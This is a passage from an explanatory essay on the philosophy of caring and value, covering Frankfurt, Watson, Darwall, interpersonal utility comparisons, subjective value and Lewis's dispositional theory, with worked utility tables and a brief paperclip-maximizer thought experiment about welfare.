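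The first objection is fair. Jeffrey's theory lets the collector give nephrite a utility of 2 and jadeite a utility of 0, or give both a utility of 1. It helps her avoid inconsistency, but she still has to decide how much each mineral matters to her. Demski's proposal also leaves most of the definition of caring intact. A state only has to settle what matters to the agent, so an agent can have states to rank even if no proposition describes the whole world. The definition would have a problem only if the agent could always discover some further distinction that mattered to it, because then no description would settle everything it cares about.

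In *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory*, Herrmann, Mohseni and Levinstein (2025) give another argument for Jeffrey and Bolker's theory. They think a decision theory should include every proposition the agent can consider, including propositions about itself, and exclude everything the agent considers impossible. Savage's theory fails on both counts. It separates the agent's actions from the events to which the agent assigns probabilities. It also requires the agent to rank every way of assigning consequences to events, including absurd ones such as a nuclear war if it rains and an alien attack if it doesn't.

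The definition of caring has a drawback because it excludes whatever the agent considers impossible. Once the woman who leaves out rice becomes certain that there are no ghosts, she no longer has any preference about whether they are hungry. An agent that is certain that shade always comes with trees can't compare shade without trees to trees without shade, so we can't use this comparison to find out which it cares about. The authors see these limits on hypothetical comparisons as an advantage. In reply to a reader, they argue that many claims about what one should have done are really lessons for similar choices in the future. But a claim about what an agent cares about is often meant to cover cases that the agent will never face.

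### Pain and other states of the agent

People have preferences about some of their own internal states, and *Values* gives the example of pain. Taking a painkiller differs from using the delusion box because it removes the pain itself, whereas the mother's pill would change her belief about her son and leave him on the mountain.

An agent can have preferences about pain only if its model includes its own states and distinguishes pain from what pain indicates. Suppose a hiker with a twisted ankle has three options, and her utility falls by 1 for each unit of pain and by 3 for each unit of injury.

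| Option | Pain | Injury | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rest | 2 | 1 | −5 |
| Rest and take a painkiller | 0 | 1 | −3 |
| Take a painkiller and walk on | 0 | 3 | −9 |

Her best option is to rest and take a painkiller. If her model included pain but not injury, taking a painkiller and walking on would seem just as good. If it included injury, and pain only as a sign of injury, she would know to rest but would see no point in the painkiller.

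Simple theories often assume that an agent is separate from its environment and models only that environment. According to *Values*, preferences about internal states break this assumption, because the agent has to be part of the world it models. The study of such agents is called embedded agency.

An agent that can model itself can also have preferences about its own beliefs. The mother gave a small positive value to believing that her son is safe, whether or not he is. Another mother might want to believe it only if it is true. She would prefer calm to worry if he is safe, and the reverse if he isn't. Her preferences about her beliefs therefore depend on whether he is safe, so a function that represents them must take both her beliefs and his condition as inputs.

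## Caring and valuing as more than preferring

A person can have preferences about her desires. A drinker may want to want less wine, and a bored doctor may wish that he still wanted to see patients. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt based an account of caring on such desires. Other philosophers have tied caring or valuing to judgement, to emotion or to concern for a particular person. On all these accounts, preferring more of something is not enough for caring about it or valuing it.

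### Wanting to go on wanting

In 1971 Frankfurt described an addict who craves a drug and hates craving it. The addict wants the drug, but he also wants to stay off it, and he wants the desire to stay off it to be the one that moves him. Frankfurt called this last kind of desire a second-order volition, which is a desire about which desire moves one to act. *Frankfurt's Theory* explains that when the addict gives in, his will is not free because it is not the will he wants. Another addict might have the same conflicting desires but not care which one moves him. Frankfurt called someone with no second-order volitions a wanton. A wanton can still think hard about how to get the drug, but has no view about whether to be someone who wants it.

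Frankfurt (2005), in *Taking Ourselves Seriously and Getting It Right*, distinguishes caring from wanting. Suppose a woman idly wants to flick a crumb off the table. She doesn't mind having this desire and wouldn't mind losing it. On Frankfurt's account, she does not care about the crumb at all, which is different from giving it a low priority. To care about something is to want it and to want to go on wanting it, at least until one has it. Someone who cares will consider it a lapse to neglect her desire, and will try to revive it if it fades.

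Wanting something for its own sake is not enough for caring about it. In an example from the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of Frankfurt's *The Reasons of Love*, Frankfurt may want an ice cream just for the pleasure of eating it, but it doesn't follow that he cares about eating it.

A defender of the preference definition can reply that the states an agent ranks include her own desires. The table compares the woman's utilities for flicking the crumb with the neighbour's for having a wooded ridge.

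| State | Crumb | Forest |
|---|---|---|
| Still wants it and gets it | 0 | 10 |
| Still wants it and doesn't get it | −1 | 0 |
| No longer wants it but gets it | 0 | 10 |
| No longer wants it and doesn't get it | 0 | 0 |

The crumb matters to the woman only in states where she still wants to flick it away, so she can avoid the bad state, in which she wants the crumb gone and it is still there, equally well by flicking it or by losing the desire. The neighbour prefers a wooded ridge even among states where she has lost interest in it. Suppose a wooded ridge has a utility of 10 for her and a bare one has 0. She thinks the ridge has a 90 per cent chance of staying wooded if she goes on wanting it, and a 50 per cent chance if she stops, because she would no longer go to planning meetings. Keeping the desire then has an expected utility of 9, and losing it has an expected utility of 5. So she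 has a reason to keep the desire alive, which Frankfurt says someone who cares will do.

Someone who wants a forest to survive has a reason to keep caring about it if her caring helps protect it. This reason disappears if the forest is safe without her. But a father who learned that his daughter would do equally well if he stopped loving her would hardly take a pill to stop loving her. Besides wanting her to do well, he has a preference about what sort of father he is. A utility function can represent this preference by assigning extra utility to every state in which he still loves her.

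Frankfurt's definition also has difficulties. He thinks that small children and nonhuman animals do not form attitudes to their own desires, which implies that a toddler who screams for her lost toy rabbit doesn't care about it. His definition also implies that a woman who longs to get over a man who left her doesn't care about him, because she wants to stop wanting him, even though her problem is that she still cares. Frankfurt accepts that people can't help caring about what they love, which fits this woman better than his definition does. Under the preference definition, both she and the toddler care.

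### Wanting without valuing

Watson (1975) objected in *Free Agency* that second-order volitions are just more desires. If the addict has two conflicting desires and also wants one of them to move him to act, he has three desires, and we still need to know why the third is more his own than the others. He could also be a wanton about his second-order volitions, not caring which of them prevails. Frankfurt had anticipated this problem and answered that a person can end the series of higher-order desires by committing himself decisively to one desire. Watson thought this was either arbitrary or an admission that the commitment makes the desire the person's own, in which case the higher-order desires are unnecessary. He also thought that people usually ask which course of action is most worth taking, not which of their desires they would like to act on.

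Watson distinguishes valuing from wanting by why the person wants the thing. A person's values are the principles and ends that he would, in a calm moment and without deceiving himself, describe as making for a good, fulfilling and defensible life. But appetite, anger and upbringing also produce desires, whatever the person judges to be good. A mother may have a sudden urge to drown her screaming child in the bath, and a squash player who is losing badly may want to smash his racquet into his opponent's face. Watson holds that they place no value at all on these acts, rather than a small value that other considerations outweigh. Frankfurt's unwilling addict fits this account, since he wants the drug but sees nothing worthwhile in taking it.

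Watson also compares two men who abstain from sex. One thinks sex has value but that a celibate life would fulfil him more. The other thinks his sexual desires are the work of the devil and that nothing counts in their favour. Only the first man thinks he is giving something up. The preference definition can capture this difference, because if we remove the first man's reasons for celibacy, he will prefer a life with sex to an otherwise identical life without it, but the second man will not.

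A more serious problem for the definition is deciding which ranking contains the agent's preferences. Watson distinguishes a person's "valuational system", which produces his judgements about what to do, from his "motivational system", which moves him to act. The addict's two systems rank the drug differently. Behaviourists look only at what he chooses, so they have to say that he prefers the drug and, by the definition, cares about it. Mentalists who treat a preference as a judgement about what is better overall can say that he prefers to stay clean but acts against that preference.

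The mentalist's answer seems right, and it fits Watson's description of valuing as ranking states by their worth. But it makes preferences harder to observe. We can't tell from the addict's behaviour alone whether he prefers the drug, which is Armstrong and Mindermann's problem again. Watson admits that the distinction is hard to draw in terms of behaviour, but he adds that if a person were never inclined to act on a supposed value, that would be evidence that he didn't hold it.

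Frankfurt doubts that judging something valuable is enough for caring about it. Most people recognise the value of many activities but reasonably take no interest in them, because they don't fit into their lives. A retired teacher may think bell-ringing is well worth doing but have no interest in it. If she would still rank a world with more bell-ringing slightly higher, all else equal, then by the preference definition she cares about it a little, which stretches the ordinary meaning of "care".

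Watson thinks that appetite can be compatible with value. Many people value a good dinner only because they get hungry, but would regret losing their hunger and living on nutritious, tasteless capsules. Their preferences are not separable, because they value the dinner and the appetite much more in combination than separately.

### Emotions and reasons

Samuel Scheffler thinks that accounts of valuing as a single belief or desire leave out how it makes people feel. In his account, which Jahn and Beck (2023), in *Do you believe in Deep Down*, quote, valuing something involves at least four things:

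- believing that it is good, valuable or worthy
- being liable to feel various emotions about it, depending on what happens to it
- tending to experience those emotions as appropriate
- tending to treat certain facts about it as reasons for action.

Someone who values her marriage is therefore vulnerable. She will be anxious when it is going badly and grieve if it ends. Todd May (2024) holds a similar view in *Care and vulnerability*, where he describes care as having two fundamental characteristics: the importance of a thing to the person and a sense of loss when something threatens it. He also asks whether someone could care without the sense of loss.

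In 2003, Niko Kolodny applied his account of valuing, which follows Scheffler's, to love. He argued that loving someone partly consists in believing that one's relationship with her is a reason to value her and the relationship. Frankfurt thinks that love creates reasons and does not need any. On his view, children are valuable to their parents because their parents love them, and that love does not usually come from noticing that the children are exceptionally valuable. Kolodny and Frankfurt could agree about how a parent ranks every state of the world and still disagree about why the parent ranks them that way.

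To test such accounts, Jahn and Beck imagine a man, Barak, who has long been a devoted partner to Abby. He falls into a severe depression. He forgets what she needs, her successes and failures hardly affect him, and he has no energy to sort out their quarrels. But if asked, he sincerely says he values the partnership. He no longer values it if valuing just consists of dispositions to act, feel and deliberate in certain ways, but he may still value it if valuing is an underlying mental state that normally causes those dispositions. Jahn and Beck think we can read Scheffler's account either way, because he only says that valuing "involves" his four elements.

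They also point out that someone who equates valuing with a single attitude can treat the emotions as effects of that attitude. A defender of the preference definition can likewise say that Barak still prefers that the partnership last, but his depression prevents this preference from having its usual effects on his feelings and conduct.

This explains Barak's case, but not everyone who has the preference values the partnership as he did. A kind acquaintance may also want the couple to stay together, yet would not grieve if they parted. The strength of the preference doesn't explain the difference either, because a rich acquaintance might give up more money to save the partnership than Barak would. So the emotional vulnerability Scheffler describes seems to be a real difference between people who share the preference, and the preference definition leaves it out.

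### Caring for a person

Preferences rank states or propositions, but the object of love can be a person. In *Welfare and Rational Care*, Darwall (2002) says that when we care for someone, we want her good for her sake. A desire for her good normally has one object, the state in which she is doing well. If the desire comes from care, it also has her as an indirect object.

Darwall argues that a person can want someone to flourish for its own sake without caring for them. He borrows John Stuart Mill's explanation of how people come to want wealth for its own sake, by associating it with other things they want. In the same way, a man might come to want Ann to flourish for its own sake but have no concern for her. If her life went badly, his unsatisfied desire would explain his frustration or disappointment, but not sadness on her behalf, which someone who cared for her would tend to feel.

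Both people could give Ann's welfare the same weight in Hänni's model and make the same sacrifices for it. Darwall adds that we often explain why someone desires another person's good by saying that he cares for her, but we never explain his caring by the desire. If he is right, a weight on Ann's welfare describes a result of caring for her.

Darwall recognises a broad sense in which people care about anything they value. A man can care intensely about whether his shirts are ironed without being concerned for the shirts' sake. A defender of the preference definition can best reply that it defines this broad sense, and that caring for a person needs a separate account. But then the definition can't distinguish a devoted friend of Ann's from a man with an odd fixation on her welfare.

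Darwall explains welfare in terms of caring. He argues that something is good for a person if it would be rational to want it for her insofar as one cares for her. A person's welfare can therefore differ from what she prefers. A depressed man may agree that an evening with friends would be better for him than staying in bed, but ask why that matters, since he doesn't think he is worth caring for. He prefers to stay in bed, while someone who cared for him would want him to go out. To avoid circularity, Darwall doesn't define caring in terms of welfare, but treats it as a natural psychological state that we can identify without a definition.

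In *Value in Ethics and Economics* (1993), Elizabeth Anderson argued that we value people, animals and things first, and that it makes sense to value most states of affairs only because we care about the people, animals or things in them. We also value them in different ways. We may love one person, respect another and admire a painting, and each attitude has its own standards for how to act and feel. On this view, caring about people and things explains how we rank states, so it would be a mistake to think that Ann's friend cares about her because he ranks states with a happy Ann highly. One can accept this and still use a ranking to describe what someone would choose.

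### Whether more friendship is better

Suppose the gardener has one close friend, Ines. The "more" in the preference definition could mean more friends, better friends or more of Ines's company. But the gardener can value Ines without wanting a second friend or being willing to exchange her for someone wittier and more reliable.

The table scores Ines 7 as a friend and a newcomer, Jo, 8. It compares three things the gardener might care about.

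| State | Total quality of her friends | Number of friends | 10 if she is still friends with Ines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps Ines | 7 | 1 | 10 |
| Swaps Ines for Jo | 8 | 1 | 0 |
| Keeps Ines and gains Jo | 15 | 2 | 10 |
| Loses Ines and gains nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The gardener would swap Ines for Jo if she cared only about total quality. If she cared only about the number of friends, she would be indifferent to the swap but want Jo as well. In the last column, which gives the attitude we were looking for, she refuses the swap and doesn't need a second friend. She still fits the definition of caring, since she prefers being friends with Ines to not being friends with her, all else equal. So the friendship case refutes only the idea that anyone who cares about a friend must want more of some general quantity, such as friendship or good company.

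The last column doesn't explain why Ines can't be replaced. Kolodny could say that the gardener's reason for valuing Ines is the history they share, which Jo lacks however charming she is. Frankfurt could say that the gardener loves Ines herself and needs no reason to.

In *The Value of Caring*, Löschke (2017) discusses Barry Maguire's example of two mothers trapped in a burning building. Becca has the only oxygen mask. She can save her own rather self-centred mother, or give the mask to Angela, whose mother does more for other people. Most people probably think that Becca should save her own mother. Classical consequentialists, who hold that everyone should bring about the impersonally best outcome, seem committed to saying that she should help Angela.

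Maguire tried to avoid this conclusion by counting the value of Becca's caring about the outcome. Suppose that the survival of Angela's mother is worth 11, the survival of Becca's mother is worth 10, and a daughter's caring about the survival of the mother who is saved adds 3. Saving Becca's mother is then worth 13, and saving Angela's is worth 11. Löschke replies that Angela cares about her mother too, so saving Angela's mother should be worth 14. If the value of caring is the same from everyone's point of view, Becca has to count Angela's caring as well as her own.

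Becca's utility function doesn't have this problem, because it represents only her own preferences and can give her mother as much extra weight as she likes. However, Löschke says that, according to common sense, Becca has more reason to save her own mother even if she doesn't care whether her mother survives. Her utility function can't account for that reason, because it only describes what she prefers.

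### Promoting and honouring

Friendship affects what a person is willing to do as well as which results she wants. The philosopher Philip Pettit distinguishes promoting a value from honouring it. A person promotes a value by acting so that there is more of it in the world, whoever produces it, and honours it by respecting it in her own conduct, even if this leaves less of it overall. For example, a pacifist honours peace but does not promote it when he refuses to fight in a war that would prevent several other wars.

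Suppose Ines has told the gardener a secret. If the gardener reveals it, the scandal will shock five other people into keeping secrets they would otherwise betray. Someone who only wanted to promote the keeping of secrets would reveal it, since one betrayal is better than five, but someone who honours the keeping of secrets would stay silent.

A utility function can represent the gardener's silence by giving more weight to her own betrayals than to other people's. If each of hers lowers utility by 100 and each of theirs lowers it by 1, betraying Ines has a utility of −100 and staying silent has a utility of −5.

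Now suppose that all the betrayals would be hers. If she doesn't reveal Ines's secret on Monday, she will get drunk on Tuesday and reveal five others. By this function, she should betray Ines, since −100 is better than −500, but someone who honours the keeping of secrets may still refuse.

We could change the function so that the penalty for a betrayal shrinks by 90% each day. Five betrayals on Tuesday then carry a total penalty of 50, less than the 100 for one on Monday, so she refuses. When Tuesday comes, one betrayal that day will also carry a larger penalty than five on Wednesday.

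This function gives strange results in other cases. Suppose that on Sunday the gardener has to choose between a party on Monday and one on Tuesday. She expects to blurt out one secret at the first and two at the second. The function ranks Tuesday's party higher, because it assigns two betrayals on that day a penalty of only 20. Hardly anyone who honours keeping secrets would see that as a reason to choose Tuesday. We could fix this too, by distinguishing betrayals she chooses from those she merely expects, but each fix makes the function more complicated.

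### What a rich utility function explains

If a state can include anything, any behaviour will fit some utility function, as the rock's does. A defender of the preference account can therefore encode the addict's hatred of his craving, the father's wish to go on loving his daughter and the gardener's refusal to betray Ines. But whether the encoding explains anything depends on where its attributes come from.

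"Still friends with Ines" is a good attribute, because we can check whether it holds without asking how the gardener ranks states. Unlike "a betrayal of the kind she refuses to commit", it also supports new predictions, for instance that she will visit Ines in hospital and turn down better company to do so. Watson similarly points out that if the strongest desire is just the one a person acts on, we explain nothing by saying that he acted on it because it was the strongest.

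Even a ranking with sensible attributes may not explain what a person cares about, because the ranking may itself follow from that caring. *Ah Motiva 2*, a 2025 essay by TsviBT, who writes about AI alignment, gives the example of wanting a parliamentary system of government. Someone with this desire wants parliament to settle questions by debate and negotiation, including questions that nobody has thought of yet. One could work out a ranking of possible worlds afterwards from what parliament decided, but working it out in advance might require simulating the debates in full. The ranking would be accurate, but it would follow from the person's commitment to a procedure.

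A utility function also doesn't determine what an agent will feel. It can represent that the gardener would rather grieve for Ines than feel nothing if Ines died, but it doesn't imply that she will grieve, because people don't choose their grief by comparing expected utilities. The encoding reply is right that preferences can represent nearly any pattern of choice these philosophers describe, but two agents with identical preferences may still differ in what they feel and in why they have those preferences. Most of these accounts of caring are about those differences.

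### The many meanings of "values"

Some of the disagreement may arise because people use "values" in different senses. In discussions of AI alignment, the word can mean the ideals that inspire someone, her ranking of possible worlds, the preferences her choices reveal, the activities she enjoys for their own sake, the goals from which her other goals derive, the things that give her life meaning, or the moral views she would hold after unlimited reflection. In everyday speech, it usually refers to something nobler, such as integrity or compassion, and seldom to sex or spite.

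People easily confuse these meanings. The world someone ranks highest in a thought experiment may barely influence what she does on an ordinary day, so we can't assume her ranking reveals her deepest motives. Alternatively, people may all be trying to describe the same thing and doing it badly. A devout man may say that his values are whatever scripture commands, but regularly find passages to support what he already wanted. His definition is then wrong, though he may still be using the word "values" for the same thing as everyone else. Either way, a claim about someone's values is hard to test until the speaker says what would count as evidence for it.

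One useful classification separates four ways something can matter to someone. It may feel pleasant or unpleasant. She may feel a desire for it, which draws her attention to it. She may judge it better than the alternatives, or she may choose it. The table applies the classification to three of the cases above.

| Case | Feeling | Felt desire | Judgement | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The unwilling addict and the drug | Perhaps no pleasure | Strong | Against | Takes it |
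| Watson's mother and drowning her child | No pleasure | Brief but strong | Against | Refrains |
| Barak and his partnership | Little | Little | In favour | Makes little effort |

No column predicts the others, so a researcher who measures one and infers the rest may be wrong. An animal could suffer without judging anything to be better than anything else, and we can at least imagine a mind that makes such judgements without feeling anything. The preference definition requires a ranking of whole states, which judgements and choices can provide but a pang of hunger can't, because it doesn't compare one state of the world with another.

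*Ah Motiva 2* raises the possibility that a value consists of parts and habits spread throughout the mind, rather than a single item. A friendship, for example, includes noticing the friend in a crowd, remembering what the two of them have done together, and having skills that work best in the friend's company. These parts support one another. A woman who has drifted apart from a friend may spot him in the street and start to care again. But if she lost everything she knew about him and kept only a feeling of warmth when she saw him, the feeling might soon fade, because nothing would draw her back into their old habits.

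The essay makes this claim most confidently about humans as they are now, and allows that a more cleanly designed mind might keep its values separate from its other abilities. Even a person could write down that someone is a good friend and trust the note later. But the essay argues that complete separation is unlikely in any mind, because valuing blueberries requires being able to recognise and find them, which takes many of the mind's other abilities.

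If this is right about people, it complicates Pollock's suggestion that they store values for a few features and compute the rest. The gardener may have no stored value for her friendship with Ines, just many habits, memories and feelings that together make her act as if she had one. Her utility function would then be a summary of these, and it might change if she moved to another town and lost some of the habits, even if she never changed her mind about Ines.

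## Subjective value: value relative to an agent

The neighbour's ranking of states is her own, however she came by it, and other people in her village rank the same states differently. Suppose the ridge is half-wooded, and the village has to decide whether to fell the remaining trees, replant the bare half or leave the ridge alone. The sawmill owner wants to leave it alone because that gives him a steady supply of timber. Felling everything would give him one very good year and then nothing. He expects the council would protect the ridge if it were fully wooded, which would force him to close at once.

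| State | Neighbour | Sawmill owner |
|---|---|---|
| Bare ridge | 0 | 0.6 |
| Half-wooded ridge | 0.7 | 1 |
| Fully wooded ridge | 1 | 0 |

Subjective value is the value a state has for a given agent. It is a function of two arguments, the state and the agent. If *u*ᵢ is agent *i*'s utility function, the subjective value of state *s* for *i* is V(*s*, *i*) = *u*ᵢ(*s*).

The sentence "A fully wooded ridge is valuable" needs a standard of comparison, because the zero point of a utility function is arbitrary. We can let "valuable" mean "better than the ridge as it is now", but the sentence still has no truth value until it names an agent. It is true that the wooded ridge is valuable to the neighbour, whose utility is 1 for the wooded ridge and 0.7 for the current one, but false that it is valuable to the sawmill owner, whose utilities are 0 and 1. The two can agree on all of this and still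 vote on opposite sides.

They happen to agree that a bare ridge would be worse than the present one. Their agreement is still two facts, one about each of them, and a villager who wanted the ridge bare would not contradict either fact.

In *2-Place and 1-Place Words*, Yudkowsky illustrates the missing argument with old magazine covers that show a bug-eyed monster carrying off a woman in a torn dress. The artist treats her attractiveness as a property of the woman alone, so he expects the monster to notice it too. Yudkowsky compares this to asking whether a building is on the left or the right side of the road without specifying the direction of travel.

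We can also supply the two arguments one at a time, which programmers call currying. If we give "plus" only the number 2, we get a function that adds 2 to any number. Similarly, if we give V only the neighbour, we get her utility function, which needs only a state. We could write that function down without mentioning her, and the sawmill owner could use it to work out that a half-wooded ridge scores 0.7. It is an empirical fact that she ranks states by this function and he ranks them by another.

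### Being wrong about subjective value

A claim about what has subjective value for a particular agent is true or false, and anyone can get it wrong, including the agent. A mayor might wrongly assume that a sawmill owner wants to fell every tree. The owner might sincerely tell people for years that he would sell the mill for half a million pounds, then realise when he gets that offer that he never wanted to sell. A behaviourist would say that he wrongly predicted his own choice, and a mentalist would say that he misjudged his own state of mind. Either mistake may be hard to distinguish from a change of heart on the day.

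People can also rank states correctly but be wrong about which state an action will bring about. *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel 2009) describes a woman who desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart, not knowing that they are incompatible and the marriage would be doomed. Suppose a happy marriage has utility 10 for her, staying single has 4 and an unhappy marriage has 0. If she is 90 per cent confident that they would be happy, the wedding has an expected utility of 9, so she wants it. But it would actually lead to an unhappy marriage, which has a value of 0 by her own ranking. A better estimate of her chances would correct the mistake without changing her preferences.

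Lewis's theory in *Dispositional theories of value* (1999; first published in 1989) is subjective because it analyses value in terms of people's attitudes, but he denies that it makes their opinions about value automatically true. So calling value "subjective" doesn't mean that a claim about it is true because someone thinks so.

### Adding up two people's utilities

We can meaningfully compare differences within the neighbour's column or within the owner's. For the owner, going from a fully wooded ridge to a half-wooded one is a gain 2.5 times as large as going from a bare ridge to a half-wooded one. But we can't say that either of them gets an absolute amount of value from the ridge, and the 1 in both columns doesn't mean that they care equally.

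Suppose the mayor ignores this and adds the columns to find out what would be best for the two of them together. Multiplying all the neighbour's utilities by 10 doesn't change her preferences, so he could do the sum in either of these ways.

| State | Total | Total with the neighbour's utilities times 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Bare ridge | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Half-wooded ridge | 1.7 | 8 |
| Fully wooded ridge | 1 | 10 |

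The half-wooded ridge has the higher total in the first case, and the fully wooded one has the higher total in the second. If we multiply the neighbour's utilities by *k*, replanting has the higher total when *k* × 1 is more than *k* × 0.7 + 1, which is when *k* is above 3⅓. Nothing in either person's preferences determines what *k* should be.

Comparing totals requires a common unit but not a common zero point, because adding 10 to every number in one column raises every total by 10 and leaves their order the same. Some other ways of combining preferences also require a common zero point. The philosopher John Rawls proposed judging social arrangements by how well off they leave the worst-off people. Under a rule like that, the utilities in the first table rank the half-wooded ridge highest, because its lower number is 0.7 and the other two states each have a 0. But if we add 10 to the owner's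 utilities, the neighbour has the lower number in every state, and the fully wooded ridge ranks highest.

The same difficulty can arise within one life. *Full Information Accounts of the Good* (Rosati 1995) mentions the view, which Allan Gibbard defends and traces to Henry Sidgwick, that comparing utilities across one person's life is as much of a problem as comparing them between people. If the neighbour stops caring about forests at sixty and takes up bridge, her preferences at forty and at seventy give us two utility functions with no common unit. We can therefore safely compare utilities within one agent only while the agent's preferences stay the same.

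### Giving everyone the same range

To compare two agents' utilities, we have to add an assumption about how their scales line up. One standard assumption is the zero-one rule, which gives each agent's worst state a utility of 0 and their best state a utility of 1. It has some appeal, since no one's preferences can be satisfied any further once they have everything they want.

The result depends heavily on which states we include. If we include only the available options, as in the table of ridges, the rule can give a slight preference the same weight as the wish to avoid a catastrophe. Suppose a landslide from a bare ridge would destroy one villager's house, while a passing motorist slightly prefers a bare ridge for the view. If the only states are a bare ridge and a wooded one, the rule assigns 1 to the state each person prefers and 0 to the other, so their preferences cancel out.

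We can avoid this by including every state the agents can rank, so that the view takes up only a tiny part of the motorist's scale. But the rule then gives less weight to the pains of people with greater ambitions. Imagine that Ana and Ben have equally painful toothaches and there is one dose of painkiller. Ana wants little beyond a quiet, comfortable life, so the toothache moves her a fifth of the way down her scale. Ben also longs to rule an empire, which takes up nearly all of his scale, so the toothache moves him only a thousandth of the way down. When we decide who gets the painkiller, the rule gives Ana's toothache 200 times the weight of Ben's.

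Daniel Hausman argued in 1995 that the zero-one rule is nonetheless the only correct way to compare how well people's preferences are satisfied. *The impossibility of interpersonal utility comparisons* explains that the rule works only if utilities are bounded. If a gardener's utility rose by 2 with each new tree, without limit, she would have no best state to score as 1, and Hausman thinks we couldn't compare her with anyone. He also considers the rule unfair. Since we need fair ways to compare people's welfare, he concludes that welfare can't be the satisfaction of preferences. People compare one another's welfare all the time, but he doubts that these everyday comparisons are about preferences. A parent deciding which child gets the last concert ticket, for example, may be thinking about which of them would enjoy it more.

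In *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, a critical note on Hausman, Weintraub replies that his arguments for the zero-one rule fail. She adds that if a lack of fair comparisons were enough to refute a theory of welfare, it would also count against other plausible theories. The definition of subjective value holds whoever is right, because it does not imply that we can compare one agent with another.

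Harsanyi suggested a different way to find the missing unit. An observer imagines having an equal chance of being any of the people involved and asks which state she would choose. If she is indifferent between replanting the ridge and leaving it alone, she is implicitly using a *k* of 3⅓. But another observer might choose differently, which would give a different *k*, so the value of *k* depends on the observer.

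### Subjective value and price

Economists also have a "subjective theory of value". W. S. Jevons, Carl Menger and Léon Walras developed it in the 1870s to explain prices by how much buyers and sellers want an additional unit of a good, rather than by the labour used to make it. This theory about markets could be false and agents would still have preferences. For example, if custom or law set every price in the village, the neighbour would still prefer more forest.

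A thing's price also differs from its value to any particular person. Suppose the neighbour would sell an old saw for anything above £40, the sawmill owner would pay up to £100 for it, and they settle on £60. By their own valuations, the neighbour gains £20 and the owner gains £40. If the saw had the same value for both of them, one person's gain from the sale would be the other's loss. People who assume that every trade has a loser may be thinking of value in this way.

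How much people will pay depends on how much money they have, so we can't conclude that the owner wants the saw more than she does. An apprentice who could offer only £20 might want it more than either of them. Prices also reflect the value of one more unit, not the whole supply, which is why water is cheap although everyone would rather lose their diamonds than all their water. People also care about many things that nobody can sell them, such as whether a son gets down from a mountain alive.

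### What to give an agent that wants only paperclips

Welfare is harder to separate from subjective value because it is also relative to an individual. An outcome can be good for the neighbour, just as it can be preferred by her. But people often have preferences about things beyond their own lives. The neighbour may want the forest to outlive her, although its fate after her death will presumably not make her life go better or worse. Sobel discusses preferences that come from team spirit, patriotism or morality, and criticises a model of welfare that doesn't distinguish them from preferences that bear on a person's own good.

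Satisfying an agent's preferences and benefiting it are completely different in the case of Clippy, an imaginary AI system that wants only for the universe to contain as many paperclips as possible. Making paperclips would satisfy Clippy's preferences, but it is much less clear what would benefit Clippy. If welfare is pleasure and Clippy feels none, nothing would. If welfare consists of things like friendship and knowledge, we could offer Clippy those, but Clippy would rather we spent the time making paperclips. Clippy isn't selfish, because it doesn't want the paperclips for itself, and it isn't altruistic either.

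Suppose Clippy is wearing out and will make only 900 more paperclips, but its body contains enough steel for 1,000. The state in which we melt it down then has a higher value for Clippy than the state in which we leave it running. If welfare is just the satisfaction of preferences, melting Clippy down is good for it. That seems too far from what we ordinarily mean by benefiting someone, though a defender of the view could still accept it.

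Many people's sympathy for Clippy also depends on facts that its utility function leaves out. If Clippy lay awake at night hoping for more paperclips, we might make it a few as a kindness, even if it would never find out. We would probably see less reason to bother if Clippy were an automated factory with no feelings, even though it ranked states in the same way.

Satisfying people's preferences can conflict with benefiting them. Suppose a friend can arrange an outing that gives a grandfather and his granddaughter 6 units of pleasure each, or one that gives the girl 10 and him none. The girl cares only about her own pleasure. The grandfather gives her pleasure a weight of 1 and his own a weight of 1/4, so the first outing is worth 7.5 to him and the second is worth 10. If the friend equates welfare with pleasure and wants to maximize the total, he will choose the first outing, which produces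 12 units instead of 10, even though the other two both prefer the second. He may have good reasons for this choice, but they don't come from the other two people's utility functions.

### What an agent would want if it knew more

The woman who wanted to marry her sweetheart needed only better beliefs about what would happen. In other cases, learning more would change how a person ranks the states themselves. Someone who has never tasted pineapple may be indifferent to having it for dessert, although she would love it if she tried it. A complete description of the dessert wouldn't help her much, because she doesn't know what it tastes like.

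Many philosophers therefore connect value to what people would want under better conditions. Lewis starts with a schematic definition of values as the things we would tend to value under ideal conditions. He then has to specify, among other things, what valuing is, which conditions are ideal and who "we" are. He takes valuing something to be desiring to desire it. The unwilling addict doesn't value the drug, because he desires it but doesn't want to desire it. Conditions are ideal, on his view, when we have the fullest possible imaginative acquaintance with the thing. To find out whether she values living in a forest, the neighbour should vividly imagine the dark winters as well as the birdsong, and see whether she then wants to want it.

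Replacing "how the agent ranks the state" with "how much the agent would want to want it after imagining it fully" changes the function V but usually leaves it with two arguments, the agent and the state, because the answer can still differ from one agent to another. Nolan (2021), in *What Would Lewis Do?*, quotes Lewis's description of his position as "subjectivism with bells and whistles" and explains that, on this view, what a person correctly calls good depends on that person's attitudes. If everyone would respond in the same way under ideal conditions, we could drop the agent from the formula. Egan (2012), in *Relativist Dispositional Theories of Value*, says a recurring problem for such theories is that people's responses may not converge.

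Lewis argued that when we investigate what is valuable, we ignore the possibility that values differ from what we are disposed to value. He said his theory explains why, because it implies that there is no such possibility. Svavarsdóttir disputes this in *Emotional Reactions and Ascriptions of Value* (2020). Her example is someone who is concerned to keep her surroundings extremely clean and neat but doubts that this has great value. Lewis could answer that this person is unsure whether she would still want to want neatness after imagining life without it. But her doubt seems to make sense even if she is sure that she would. Svavarsdóttir concludes that Lewis hasn't shown that his theory captures our ordinary concept of value, though one might defend it as a proposal to change the concept.

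She also considers the complaint that learning what we are disposed to value doesn't help us decide whether to keep valuing it. She suggests that the point of asking may be to imagine and respond, rather than to get the answer. If so, an oracle who announced the answer would be as unwelcome as someone who names the murderer when we are on the first page of a thriller.

Peter Railton's theory of welfare, or a person's good, replaces the better-informed agent with a better-informed adviser. A fully informed version of the gardener would know every plant by sight and not need a field guide, but the actual gardener could use one. Railton therefore asks what the informed version would want her actual self to want if she were in her actual self's situation. This avoids giving the gardener the tastes of someone who knows everything.

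### Whether full information gives one answer

The adviser still has to know what each possible life would be like for the person she advises. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that this requirement makes the approach unworkable. *Against utilitarianism* reconstructs his argument step by step and distinguishes two ways the adviser might acquire the knowledge.

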